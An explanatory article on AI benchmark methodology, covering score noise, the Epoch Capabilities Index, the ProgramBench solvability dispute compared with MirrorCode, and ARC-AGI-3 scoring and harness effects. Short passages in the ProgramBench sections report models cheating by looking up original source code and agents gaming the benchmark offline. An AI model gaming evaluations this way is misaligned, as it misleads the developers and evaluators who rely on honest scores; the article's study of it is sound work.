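| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, the usual score predicted no better than a coin toss, but the probabilities were informative. Using them improved predictions on 90% of the benchmarks overall. A larger benchmark wasn't always better. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen for their high ratio of signal to noise, predicted the order better than the whole test.

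This remedy suits a developer more than an outside evaluator, who often can't see the probabilities a commercial model assigns. It also needs a reference answer in words or code. A task such as rebuilding a large program may have thousands of correct solutions, and a good model could give a low probability to the one in the answer key.

### Placing hard and easy tests on one scale

Since any one benchmark is informative only over a limited range, people who want to follow progress for many years have to join several together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It applies the S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which plays the part of discrimination:

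expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A simplified example with a slope of 1 shows how this places a hard benchmark on the scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 2% on a hard one. By the formula, the hard benchmark is 3.9 units more difficult. Model B scores 90% and 20%, which gives a difference of 3.6 units. The best estimate is between 3.6 and 3.9. A later model that has saturated the easy benchmark can then take only the hard one and still be placed on the same scale as A and B.

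The calculation needs some models that score above the floor on the hard benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index treats a score of zero as 0.1%, because its statistical method can't handle an exact zero. The benchmark's slope determines how far below its difficulty that score places a model. The gap is about 33 points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope of 0.21, and about 86 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08. For comparison, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every model scores zero, the scores can't show whether the slope is closer to ARC-AGI's or WeirdML's, so nobody can tell how far away the first successes are.

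*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, acknowledges that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because they had few high scores and most of their results lay on the flat part of the curve. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so every model has some results on the informative part of a curve.

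*A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how precisely one score determines a model's place on the index. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest level, a score of 50% corresponds to 161.6 points, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% to 176, give or take 4. The curve relating scores to points is symmetrical, so a score of 5% would be as imprecise as one of 95%. According to the post, its assumption about noise is least accurate near the ends of the curve.

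A single scale also hides differences in what models are good at. In the data behind the index, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both people and models. The paper tests an index with four kinds of ability instead of one.

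### What is a percentage point worth?

Even a precise score can mislead people about how fast AI is improving, because the size of a jump depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers happened to collect. Unlike metres and minutes, percentage points on a mixed set of tasks are not natural units. If 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks need the same skill, a model that acquires it gains 60 points at once, which looks like a breakthrough on a chart. With only five such tasks, the same advance would look minor.

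A rise from 0% to 10% is therefore not necessarily the same amount of progress as a rise from 50% to 60%, and a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI is halfway to mastering a field. People can still use such scores to rank models roughly or to note when a model first completes a particular task, but the slope of the chart isn't a reliable measure of how fast AI is progressing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index removes part of this distortion because it estimates how difficult each benchmark is instead of treating all percentage points alike. But its units are arbitrary too, since Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same.

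One alternative is to measure in a unit that people already understand. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts this approach with Epoch AI's index, which can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity, but is harder to interpret for the same reason.

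The two measures largely agree. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, while single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%. But using time horizons means measuring or estimating how long people take to do the tasks, which gets harder as tasks get longer, and critics question whether the concept works outside software.

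## Whether the tasks can be done: the dispute over ProgramBench

These calculations assume that a good enough model could pass the tasks. When researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released ProgramBench in May 2026, no model could fully rebuild any of its 200 programs. Many people doubted that any model ever could, and some critics concluded that nobody could.

### How the makers built the tasks

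Yang and colleagues used an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do most of the work of building ProgramBench. For each open-source project, the agent first compiled the source code into an executable, the file that a computer runs. It then wrote tests of the program's behaviour. Finally, it removed the source code and anything else that showed how the program worked inside, leaving the executable and the user documentation.

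The model being tested can run the executable with any input, but can't open the file to study its instructions. It may write its own version in any programming language. It has six hours, 1,000 steps and no internet access. The team had tried allowing internet access, but a panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code.

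The hidden tests run the new program and check that it does what the original did. The agent that wrote them measured which lines of the original code they reached and kept adding tests for the rest. The tests reached about 80% of the lines on average, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests. The team discarded tests that the original program did not pass consistently and tests that a dummy program could pass, which left 248,853. A task is fully resolved if the new program passes all the task's tests, and almost resolved if it passes at least 95%.

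Such thorough tests are hard to pass with a half-finished program. But the agent that wrote them could read the source code, and the models can't. Most of the dispute is about whether some tests therefore cover features that a model has no reasonable way to find.

### Can a model find everything that the tests check?

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of seqtk, one of the 200 programs, which processes biological sequences. Users type a subcommand to choose what it does. According to the post, the hidden tests use two subcommands, hrum and kfreq, that are missing from the documentation given to the models, and the agent that wrote the tests knew this. The post compares such features to a backdoor, which makes a program behave quite differently when someone enters a particular string.

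Yang and colleagues expected this objection. They argue that the tasks are "solvable by construction", because every test checks something that the original program visibly does, and a model can run the original with the same input and see the result. They concede that a feature would be nearly impossible to discover if no documentation or help text revealed it. But they report that their review of all 200 projects found no such feature, and that an audit found no test using an undocumented flag or subcommand.

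If the post is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one task. Anyone can check the post's claim because it names the program and both subcommands, while the paper gives only the audit's totals. The seqtk example is therefore stronger evidence than those totals until someone refutes it.

A model could still find the subcommands by trying every combination of letters, so the tests are not strictly impossible. There are 456,976 four-letter combinations and about 11.9 million five-letter ones. If each try took a thousandth of a second, the 20 processors available to each model would get through the longer list in about ten minutes. But the model would first have to suspect that hidden subcommands existed, and finding them this way would show little about its programming ability. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that tests of undiscoverable features would encourage this sort of blind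 search. A model that remembered seqtk's source code from its training data would not need to search, so the tests could reward the memorisation that the benchmark's makers tried to rule out.

Seqtk also matters because the makers class it as one of their 28 easy tasks, and the first full successes should come from that group. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single unfair test spoils a task. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and these were scattered at random, they would spoil about half of the tasks.

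Unfair tests can't explain the rest of the results, though. Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 51% of the tests per task, and 74% on the easy tasks. To blame the benchmark for these failures, a critic would have to show that about a quarter of the tests for the simplest programs were unfair. In roughly 18% of all runs, the model's program passed no more than 5% of the tests. The models clearly failed many ordinary tests too, and would have scored at or near zero on full resolution even if every test had been fair.

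### FFmpeg, people and tests that the original fails

The complaint about documentation is strongest for FFmpeg, the audio and video converter. A critic who opened the files supplied to the models found little more than a short introduction that referred readers to online documentation, which the models can't access. FFmpeg supports many formats, and the official description of a single video format can be hundreds of pages long.

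The makers answer that the executable is also a source of information. Programs usually list their options when a user asks for help, and a model can try each one. This works well for a small utility. But FFmpeg's list of supported formats doesn't show how to decode them, and working that out from sample files could take an expert years. A model might know the published standards from its training, as a specialist would, but it would still have to write an enormous program in six hours. The hidden tests run just under half of FFmpeg's code, which makes the job smaller but still large.

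The critics are probably right that nobody could finish the largest programs under the benchmark's limits, but this criticism doesn't apply to most of the tasks. The makers class 29 of the 200 tasks as hard, and the smallest program has 212 lines of code.

The complaint that there is no human baseline is also correct. Yang and colleagues did not run a formal study with people. They guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, if not weeks or months, so by their estimate a person with the models' six hours would fail it. They point out that any general-purpose programming language can reproduce what a program in another one does, a standard result in computer science. This shows that a model's choice of language can't make a task impossible, but it doesn't show how long the task would take.

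Another objection came from a reader of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* who looked through the test files. Every set of tests the reader opened included many labelled "gold_fail", meaning that the original program had failed them. One task had 79, about 10% of its tests. The reader took this as a sign that the makers had generated the tests badly. But these tests are on an ignore list and do not count towards the score. The makers ran the original programs to find and remove such tests.

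A smaller version of the objection still holds. A programmer who publishes as bencalvert04 adapted ProgramBench to run in Harbor, another testing framework, and included a way to submit the original programs as if they were a model's work. According to the instructions, the originals are expected to score slightly below 100% on average, partly because some tests are flaky, meaning that they sometimes fail even when the program is correct. If so, ProgramBench's filter did not remove every flaky test. Partial scores would hardly change, but a perfect program could miss full resolution by chance. If ten tests each failed one time in ten, it would pass them all only about 35% of the time.

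The same reader was suspicious because Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 2.9% where the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 71.5%. These must be results for a single task, since the two models average 51% and 49% over the whole benchmark. Opus could have scored that low even if the tests were sound, because a program with one serious fault, such as failing to start, would fail nearly every test.

Some programs' output also depends on small implementation details, such as the order in which they add decimal numbers. Yang and colleagues identified five programs where this could make it unfair to require an exact match, including two for geographic data and one that simulates molecules. They read the tests for all five and found no test that relied on such details.

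At least one company, Vetto, thought the benchmark could be fairer. Its *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 new tasks of the same kind, with additional checks for fairness, duplicated tests and faults in the test environment.

### The comparison with MirrorCode

MirrorCode, the similar benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, came out in full in June 2026, a month after ProgramBench. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of it. The same model had fully resolved none of ProgramBench's tasks. When ProgramBench appeared, one of MirrorCode's developers, who already had early results, suspected that ProgramBench's makers had not got the models to perform as well as they could, or that the tasks were unfair or impossible, or both.

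The two benchmarks differ in several ways that could affect the score:

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, prepared mostly by an AI agent | 25, vetted by people |
| What the model receives | The executable and documentation | The executable, documentation, example tests and a tool that runs them |
| Share of tests hidden from the model | 100% | 34% on average |
| Limits on one attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens for most programs, with no time limit |
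| Cost of running Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.81 per task on average | $251 for gotree, a program with about 16,000 lines |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7, with every test passed | 0% | 56% |

The ProgramBench team knew of an early version of MirrorCode, whose developers had picked four programs that a human engineer could plausibly rebuild. The team decided against choosing programs by hand because they found it too subjective to separate a program's meaningful behaviour from accidents of how someone wrote it. For example, the eighth decimal place of a result is irrelevant in most programs but may matter a great deal in one that calculates a satellite's path. They also thought that such vetting would not scale to a large benchmark.

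MirrorCode shows that models can rebuild whole programs from documentation, examples and observed behaviour, and match their output exactly. This refutes the broadest version of the "impossible" charge, that no model could do this kind of work. But MirrorCode can't show which ProgramBench tasks are fair, or which of the differences in the table caused the gap.

The budget is the most obvious difference. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that one attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. But more time would not have helped most models on ProgramBench, because in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs the model submitted its program before reaching any limit. Only one run used all 1,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks, so a longer limit might have improved its results.

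The example tests may matter more. A model working on MirrorCode can run them at any point to check whether its program still fails any. On ProgramBench, a model has to devise its own comparisons with the original program, and if it doesn't choose the right ones, it may miss the remaining errors and stop too early. This may be why GPT 5.4 stopped after so few commands. That was partly the model's failing, since a careful engineer would have kept checking. But ProgramBench therefore tests how thoroughly a model explores, while MirrorCode gives the model some of the information it would otherwise have to discover.

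An experiment by Samway, D'souza and colleagues (October 2026) supports this explanation. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, they compared single agents with teams on ProgramBench, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In each team, a lead agent gave jobs to several workers and combined the results. The teams passed more tests than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The researchers then limited the workers to exploring the original program and helping to plan, while the lead wrote and checked all the code. This team did as well as one that delegated every stage of the work, at half the cost.

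On a small set of tasks from Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the outline of the code and the tests, the workers instead helped most by writing code. So too little exploration seems to hold agents back on ProgramBench in particular. This counts against the claim that models fail mainly because the missing behaviour can't be found, since a single agent had stopped looking when at least some of it could still be found. However, the gains were smaller on the harder tasks, so the experiment is weaker evidence about programs like FFmpeg.

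The models' partial scores differ too. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, models that fail a MirrorCode task typically still pass at least 90% of its tests. On ProgramBench, the median run passed 32%. A few unfair tests per task could explain why a model stops just short of 100%, but not a gap this wide. Differences in the programs, the help the models got and the effort they made are more likely causes.

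Even vetted tasks can produce harsh results under a strict rule. The best attempts at gotree, a toolkit for biologists, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect and cites gotree as an example of what models can already do, but acknowledges that models have not strictly solved it. MirrorCode doesn't have a clear human baseline either. A programmer who tried some of its tasks by hand wrote that he didn't think he had ever reached a full score, and that much of the work on the benchmark had gone into removing unfair programs.

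Researchers could separate these explanations by showing models a third of the hidden tests for a sample of ProgramBench's tasks. If Claude Opus 4.7 then rebuilt many of the small programs, lack of feedback would be the main reason for its original score of zero. If it kept failing the same few tests on each program, those tests would be worth checking for faults.

For simply comparing models in mid-2026, MirrorCode was the more useful of the two. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on it, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes its makers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. No model succeeded on MirrorCode's largest programs, which left room for later models to improve.

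### What happened to the scores

The score of zero lasted about a week. On 12 May 2026, Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It succeeded at two settings that make it reason for longer, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. The program, cmatrix, fills a terminal window with falling characters like those in *The Matrix*, and ProgramBench's creators class the task as easy. The paper had tested its nine models at their default settings, so the success may be partly due to the extra reasoning as well as to the newer model.

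One solved task disproves the claim that the whole benchmark is impossible. It says nothing about seqtk or FFmpeg.

ProgramBench scores published for Claude Fable 5 in the following months may belong to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards switched to a less capable model on every ProgramBench task. The safeguards may have reacted because the benchmark's own instructions describe it as "a reverse-engineering benchmark", and reverse engineering is also a common step in finding security flaws.

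Its successor did better, solving 14 of the 200 tasks (7.0%) and ranking third of 66 models, according to *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that runs models on many benchmarks. The highest almost-resolved score appears to have risen much faster, from 3.0% at launch to 70.5% in second-hand reports from October 2026. If that figure is right, the best model could reproduce at least 95% of the tested behaviour for about 140 programs. Most of what their tests check must then be discoverable, and any remaining unfairness would have to lie in the few tests the model still fails.

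These two measures are easy to confuse, and quoting 70.5% as the share of programs that AI can rebuild would greatly overstate the result. The two measures could also converge quickly, because all-or-nothing scores can jump.

Shortly after the launch, an interviewer from Snorkel AI asked Yang when a model would reach 80%. He guessed a year, which he called optimistic, or perhaps a year and a half, which would mean between May and November 2027. He expected models to manage focused tools such as ripgrep, which searches text, well before FFmpeg. Models may reach 80% sooner than he guessed if almost-resolved tasks count, but 80% fully resolved means 160 programs, and a score of 14 is far below that. The outcome will also test the benchmark, which most of the original debate did not. If models come to pass nearly every test but still can't complete certain easy tasks, the critics will have been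 right about those tasks.

### Ways to prove that a task can be done

ProgramBench relies on the most common kind of proof that a task can be done, a reference solution. The original program passes all the tests except flaky ones, so at least one program can satisfy them. But the people who wrote the original did not have to discover its features from outside, so the reference solution doesn't show that someone could produce a passing program with the information and time that the model gets.

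Benchmark makers can close part of this gap by giving the agent that writes the tests only the executable and the documentation. It could then test only features that it had found in the same way as a model would, though the tests would probably cover less of the code. To keep the wider coverage, makers could instead ask a second person or agent, without access to the source code, to show for every test where a model could learn about the feature. This check would very likely have caught hrum and kfreq.

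The most convincing proof that a task can be done is for a person to complete it under the same conditions as the model. This costs too much for large programs but is affordable for small ones, and a few successes among ProgramBench's 28 easy tasks would have answered much of the criticism at launch. If engineers succeeded with help from current AI models, that would also show that the task is possible, though not that people can do it alone.

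The easiest proof that a task can be done is a model's success, because it comes from running the benchmark. But it only counts if the model didn't cheat. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team has described agents gaming the benchmark even without internet access, so someone needs to read the record of a run before treating it as proof. Epoch AI tested MirrorCode by telling agents to cheat, and none succeeded. A model may also have relied on its memory of the original code, in which case its success doesn't show that anyone could work out the program's behaviour without seeing that code. Epoch AI can't rule this out for MirrorCode, but found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they had apparently seen.

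Waiting for models to show that the tasks are possible also leaves fewer unsolved tasks for measuring later progress. MirrorCode's makers could be confident that many of its tasks were fair partly because models were already solving them before the release.

For tasks that no model has completed, researchers can combine the results of many failed attempts. Suppose a program has 770 tests and the best attempt passes 700. If other attempts, by any model, passed each of the remaining 70 at least once, then each test can be passed individually. A person can inspect any test that no attempt has passed. This takes almost no extra work once the runs exist, and it doesn't require a complete solution from anyone. It wouldn't prove that a model could pass all 770 tests in a single attempt, but the original program already shows that one program can pass them all.

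## Whether the models had a fair try: harness and scoring in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games that ARC Prize released two months before ProgramBench came out. People had completed every game before the launch, whereas nobody had shown by ProgramBench's release that a person could finish its tasks under the limits set for models. The leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so critics instead asked whether the scoring rule and the harness had given them a fair try.

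### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes how the games work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine rules that the player should have learned by then.

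Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers during a test. It keeps the remaining 55 for a competition in which entries run without internet access. Official scores come from the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones for both people and models.

ARC Prize tested whether people could play the games by paying nearly 500 members of the public to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they completed, and had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games this way. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had completed every level.

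This is strong evidence that the tasks can be done, but it doesn't show that most people find them easy. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players of one public game, r11l, completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another, bp35. Across the public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

### How the score works

For each level that a model completes, the scoring program divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning does not lower the score.

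Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the points and the last 6/21. The overall score is the average across games. At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best human player took, and no level could earn more than 100%.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%. In an official run, the model in the example would have to stop after 50 actions and score zero on the level.

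A model can complete levels and still score below 1%. If it finishes only the first level of every six-level game and takes three times as many actions as the baseline, it scores (1/3)² × 1/21, or about 0.5%.

### The critics' charges and the April revision

ARC Prize's launch message, as reposted in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, was "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Critics objected that the two percentages measure different things. The human figure means at least two people completed each game, while a model scores 100% only if it completes every level about as efficiently as the baseline player.

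OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits if the human score looks low, but its estimate is plausible because people completed only 42% of their attempts. The launch message therefore exaggerated the gap between people and models, though the gap between 48% and 0.26% would still be huge.

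Critics also called the baseline skewed. Each level's baseline comes from the second-best of about ten players, who is unusually efficient and could be a different person each time. A model could therefore play better overall than any single tester and still score below 100%.

The squared penalty also seemed harsh, since a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% for a level it completes. ARC Prize replies that without squaring, that model would get 50%, and the score would not distinguish well enough between nearly human play and much less efficient play.

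The cap on each level's score meant that a player who beat the baseline on almost every level couldn't make up for one bad level. The designers wanted a cap because a model might find a trick that finishes a 20-action level in 2 actions, and that level could then dominate the game's score.

In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. One reason was that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action counts unreachable, so a very tight baseline partly rewarded luck. ARC Prize reports that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

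The difference was even smaller for the launch models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in launch week, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, and 0.50% in the revised paper. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which must have another cause, because an easier baseline can't lower a score.

The old baseline and cap explain very little of the low scores. If the median player needs 40% more actions than the second-best player, the new baseline roughly doubles a model's score on the levels it completes, because 1.4² is about 2. But doubling 0.25% gives only 0.5%, and changing the baseline doesn't raise the score on levels the model never completes.

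The revision includes no test of the effect of squaring, but we can use the limit on actions to estimate the most it could have lowered a score. A completed level earns at least 4% with squaring and at least 20% without it, so removing the square could multiply a score by five at most. Opus 4.6's score would have gone from 0.50% to no more than 2.5%.

In the game ar25, Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, completed only the first of eight levels and scored 0.15%. Without squaring, it would have scored about 0.65%. Even if it had matched the human baseline on that level, it would have scored only 2.8%, because the first level is worth 1/36 of the game.

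These calculations use the actual runs. With more actions, the models might have completed more levels, which would have raised their scores noticeably under a rule without squaring. The April revision didn't address that possibility or change the harness.

### What a model remembers between moves

The official harness gave a model a short prompt saying it was playing a game and should win, then asked for one action at a time. The model had no tools for running code or keeping files. ARC Prize argued that a truly general AI would not need help designed for a particular test, and pointed out that the human testers had no such help.

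It also cited an experiment from before the launch. Researchers built harnesses using only three public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run code to search the record of its earlier moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

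ARC Prize concluded that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. But it did carry over to tr87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had used. The result also shows that a model could score 0% in the official harness on a game it could play almost perfectly with better access to its own history.

In May 2026, ARC Prize still looked for the causes of failure mainly in the models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff reviewed 160 recorded runs with AI tools and checked the findings by hand. The models often identified what an action did without working out how it could help them win. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game with the false theory that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second level, where the theory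 failed. GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect that was the key to the game ar25, but kept returning to other explanations.

Two months later, OpenAI found that the harness could make a model lose track in this way. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work the game out again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 past grids, while the sixth level of one public game takes a person about 50 actions.

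OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old parts of the conversation when space runs out. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting gave it information about the games, so the original harness had clearly been lowering its score.

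The harness may therefore have caused some of the failures that ARC Prize had blamed on the models' reasoning, but probably not most of them. Even if GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% on the semi-private games had also tripled, it would have been only 1.3%.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, accepted OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected to harnesses made for the benchmark but not to general settings available to every customer. He was willing to let companies use different settings if they clearly reported them and the cost.

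The Decoder's headline comparison is between OpenAI's 38.3% and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI used the public games, while official scores come from the harder semi-private ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5.

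### Separating the model from the harness

The best official score rose from 0.5% at launch to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.2% for Opus 5 on 24 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning.

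Better models may not account for all of this rise. According to The Decoder, people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. If so, part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came from the difference in interfaces.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September make the two effects easier to separate, because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses on the same semi-private games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

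| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

In the standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much the model reasons, but with the Provider Adapter the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to reconstruct what it knew, and does this better when it can think for longer. If the model keeps its reasoning, it can work out a rule once and reuse it, which would also explain why the runs with the Provider Adapter were cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness.

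In the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness kept.

OpenAI's July experiment provides a rough comparison with an earlier model. These are the scores at maximum effort:

| Model and games | Private reasoning deleted | Private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
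| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both the harness and the model affected the scores, but the model mattered more. Keeping the reasoning instead of deleting it added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 49 points in the harness that deletes reasoning and 60 in the one that keeps it. These figures probably understate Astra's advantage, because it faced harder games. Astra would have stayed at 62.7% without the better harness, and Sol was still far from the top score with a similar one.

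News reports often missed this distinction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised was also the highest of six results, but this hardly matters because all six were above 96%.

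The harness affects scores more on ARC-AGI-3 than on SWE-bench Verified, where Epoch AI found differences of up to 11 and 15 points. One reason may be that a coding agent can reopen the project's files if it forgets something, while a player who forgets the rules of an unfamiliar game has nowhere to look them up.

### Earlier models in richer harnesses

Some researchers have scored close to 100% with models that did badly in the official harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program. The model checks the program's predictions against what happens in the game, corrects the program, and uses it to plan moves. In July 2026 the team reported 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

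These scores are less impressive than they look. The team ran each game once, repeated those that scored below 80% with a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. It also used the public games, which anyone building a harness can study in advance. *Schema* (2026), the team's paper, explains that academic researchers have little choice, because ARC Prize doesn't release the hidden games for general academic use. ARC Prize has shown how little a public score can mean by publishing a program that replays human moves and gets 100% on the public games.

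Extra tools don't guarantee a high score either. In May 2026 ARC Prize tried OpenClaw, an agent harness that has memory and can run code. The community leaderboard quoted in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists its score as 5.2%, at a cost of $2,912.

The competition uses hidden games, so it is a better test of whether a specially built harness works on unfamiliar games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates competition results from results on the public games because competitors must run their systems offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours, while public results often come from large commercial models without those limits.

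*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder compressed to fit the hardware. The agents tested their ideas in short sequences of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs to files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. He concludes that many choices contributed to the score and no single component explains it.

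The research group Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That score and Frieder's are strong evidence against ARC Prize's claim at launch that specially built harnesses don't work on unseen games. ARC Prize also doubted that such harnesses would help with other kinds of task, and these results don't test that. A harness may work on coloured-grid games in general but be useless for repairing software.

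### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. It uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too.

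An identical interface can put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to have their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions that don't occur in the company's own products. The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal reports that in ARC Prize's results of 4 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% but doesn't name the harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with the adapter.

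A harness that keeps a model's reasoning seems fairer for comparisons with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The same argument doesn't justify letting a model write and run programs, because the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats scores from harnesses with such tools as results for the model and its tools together.

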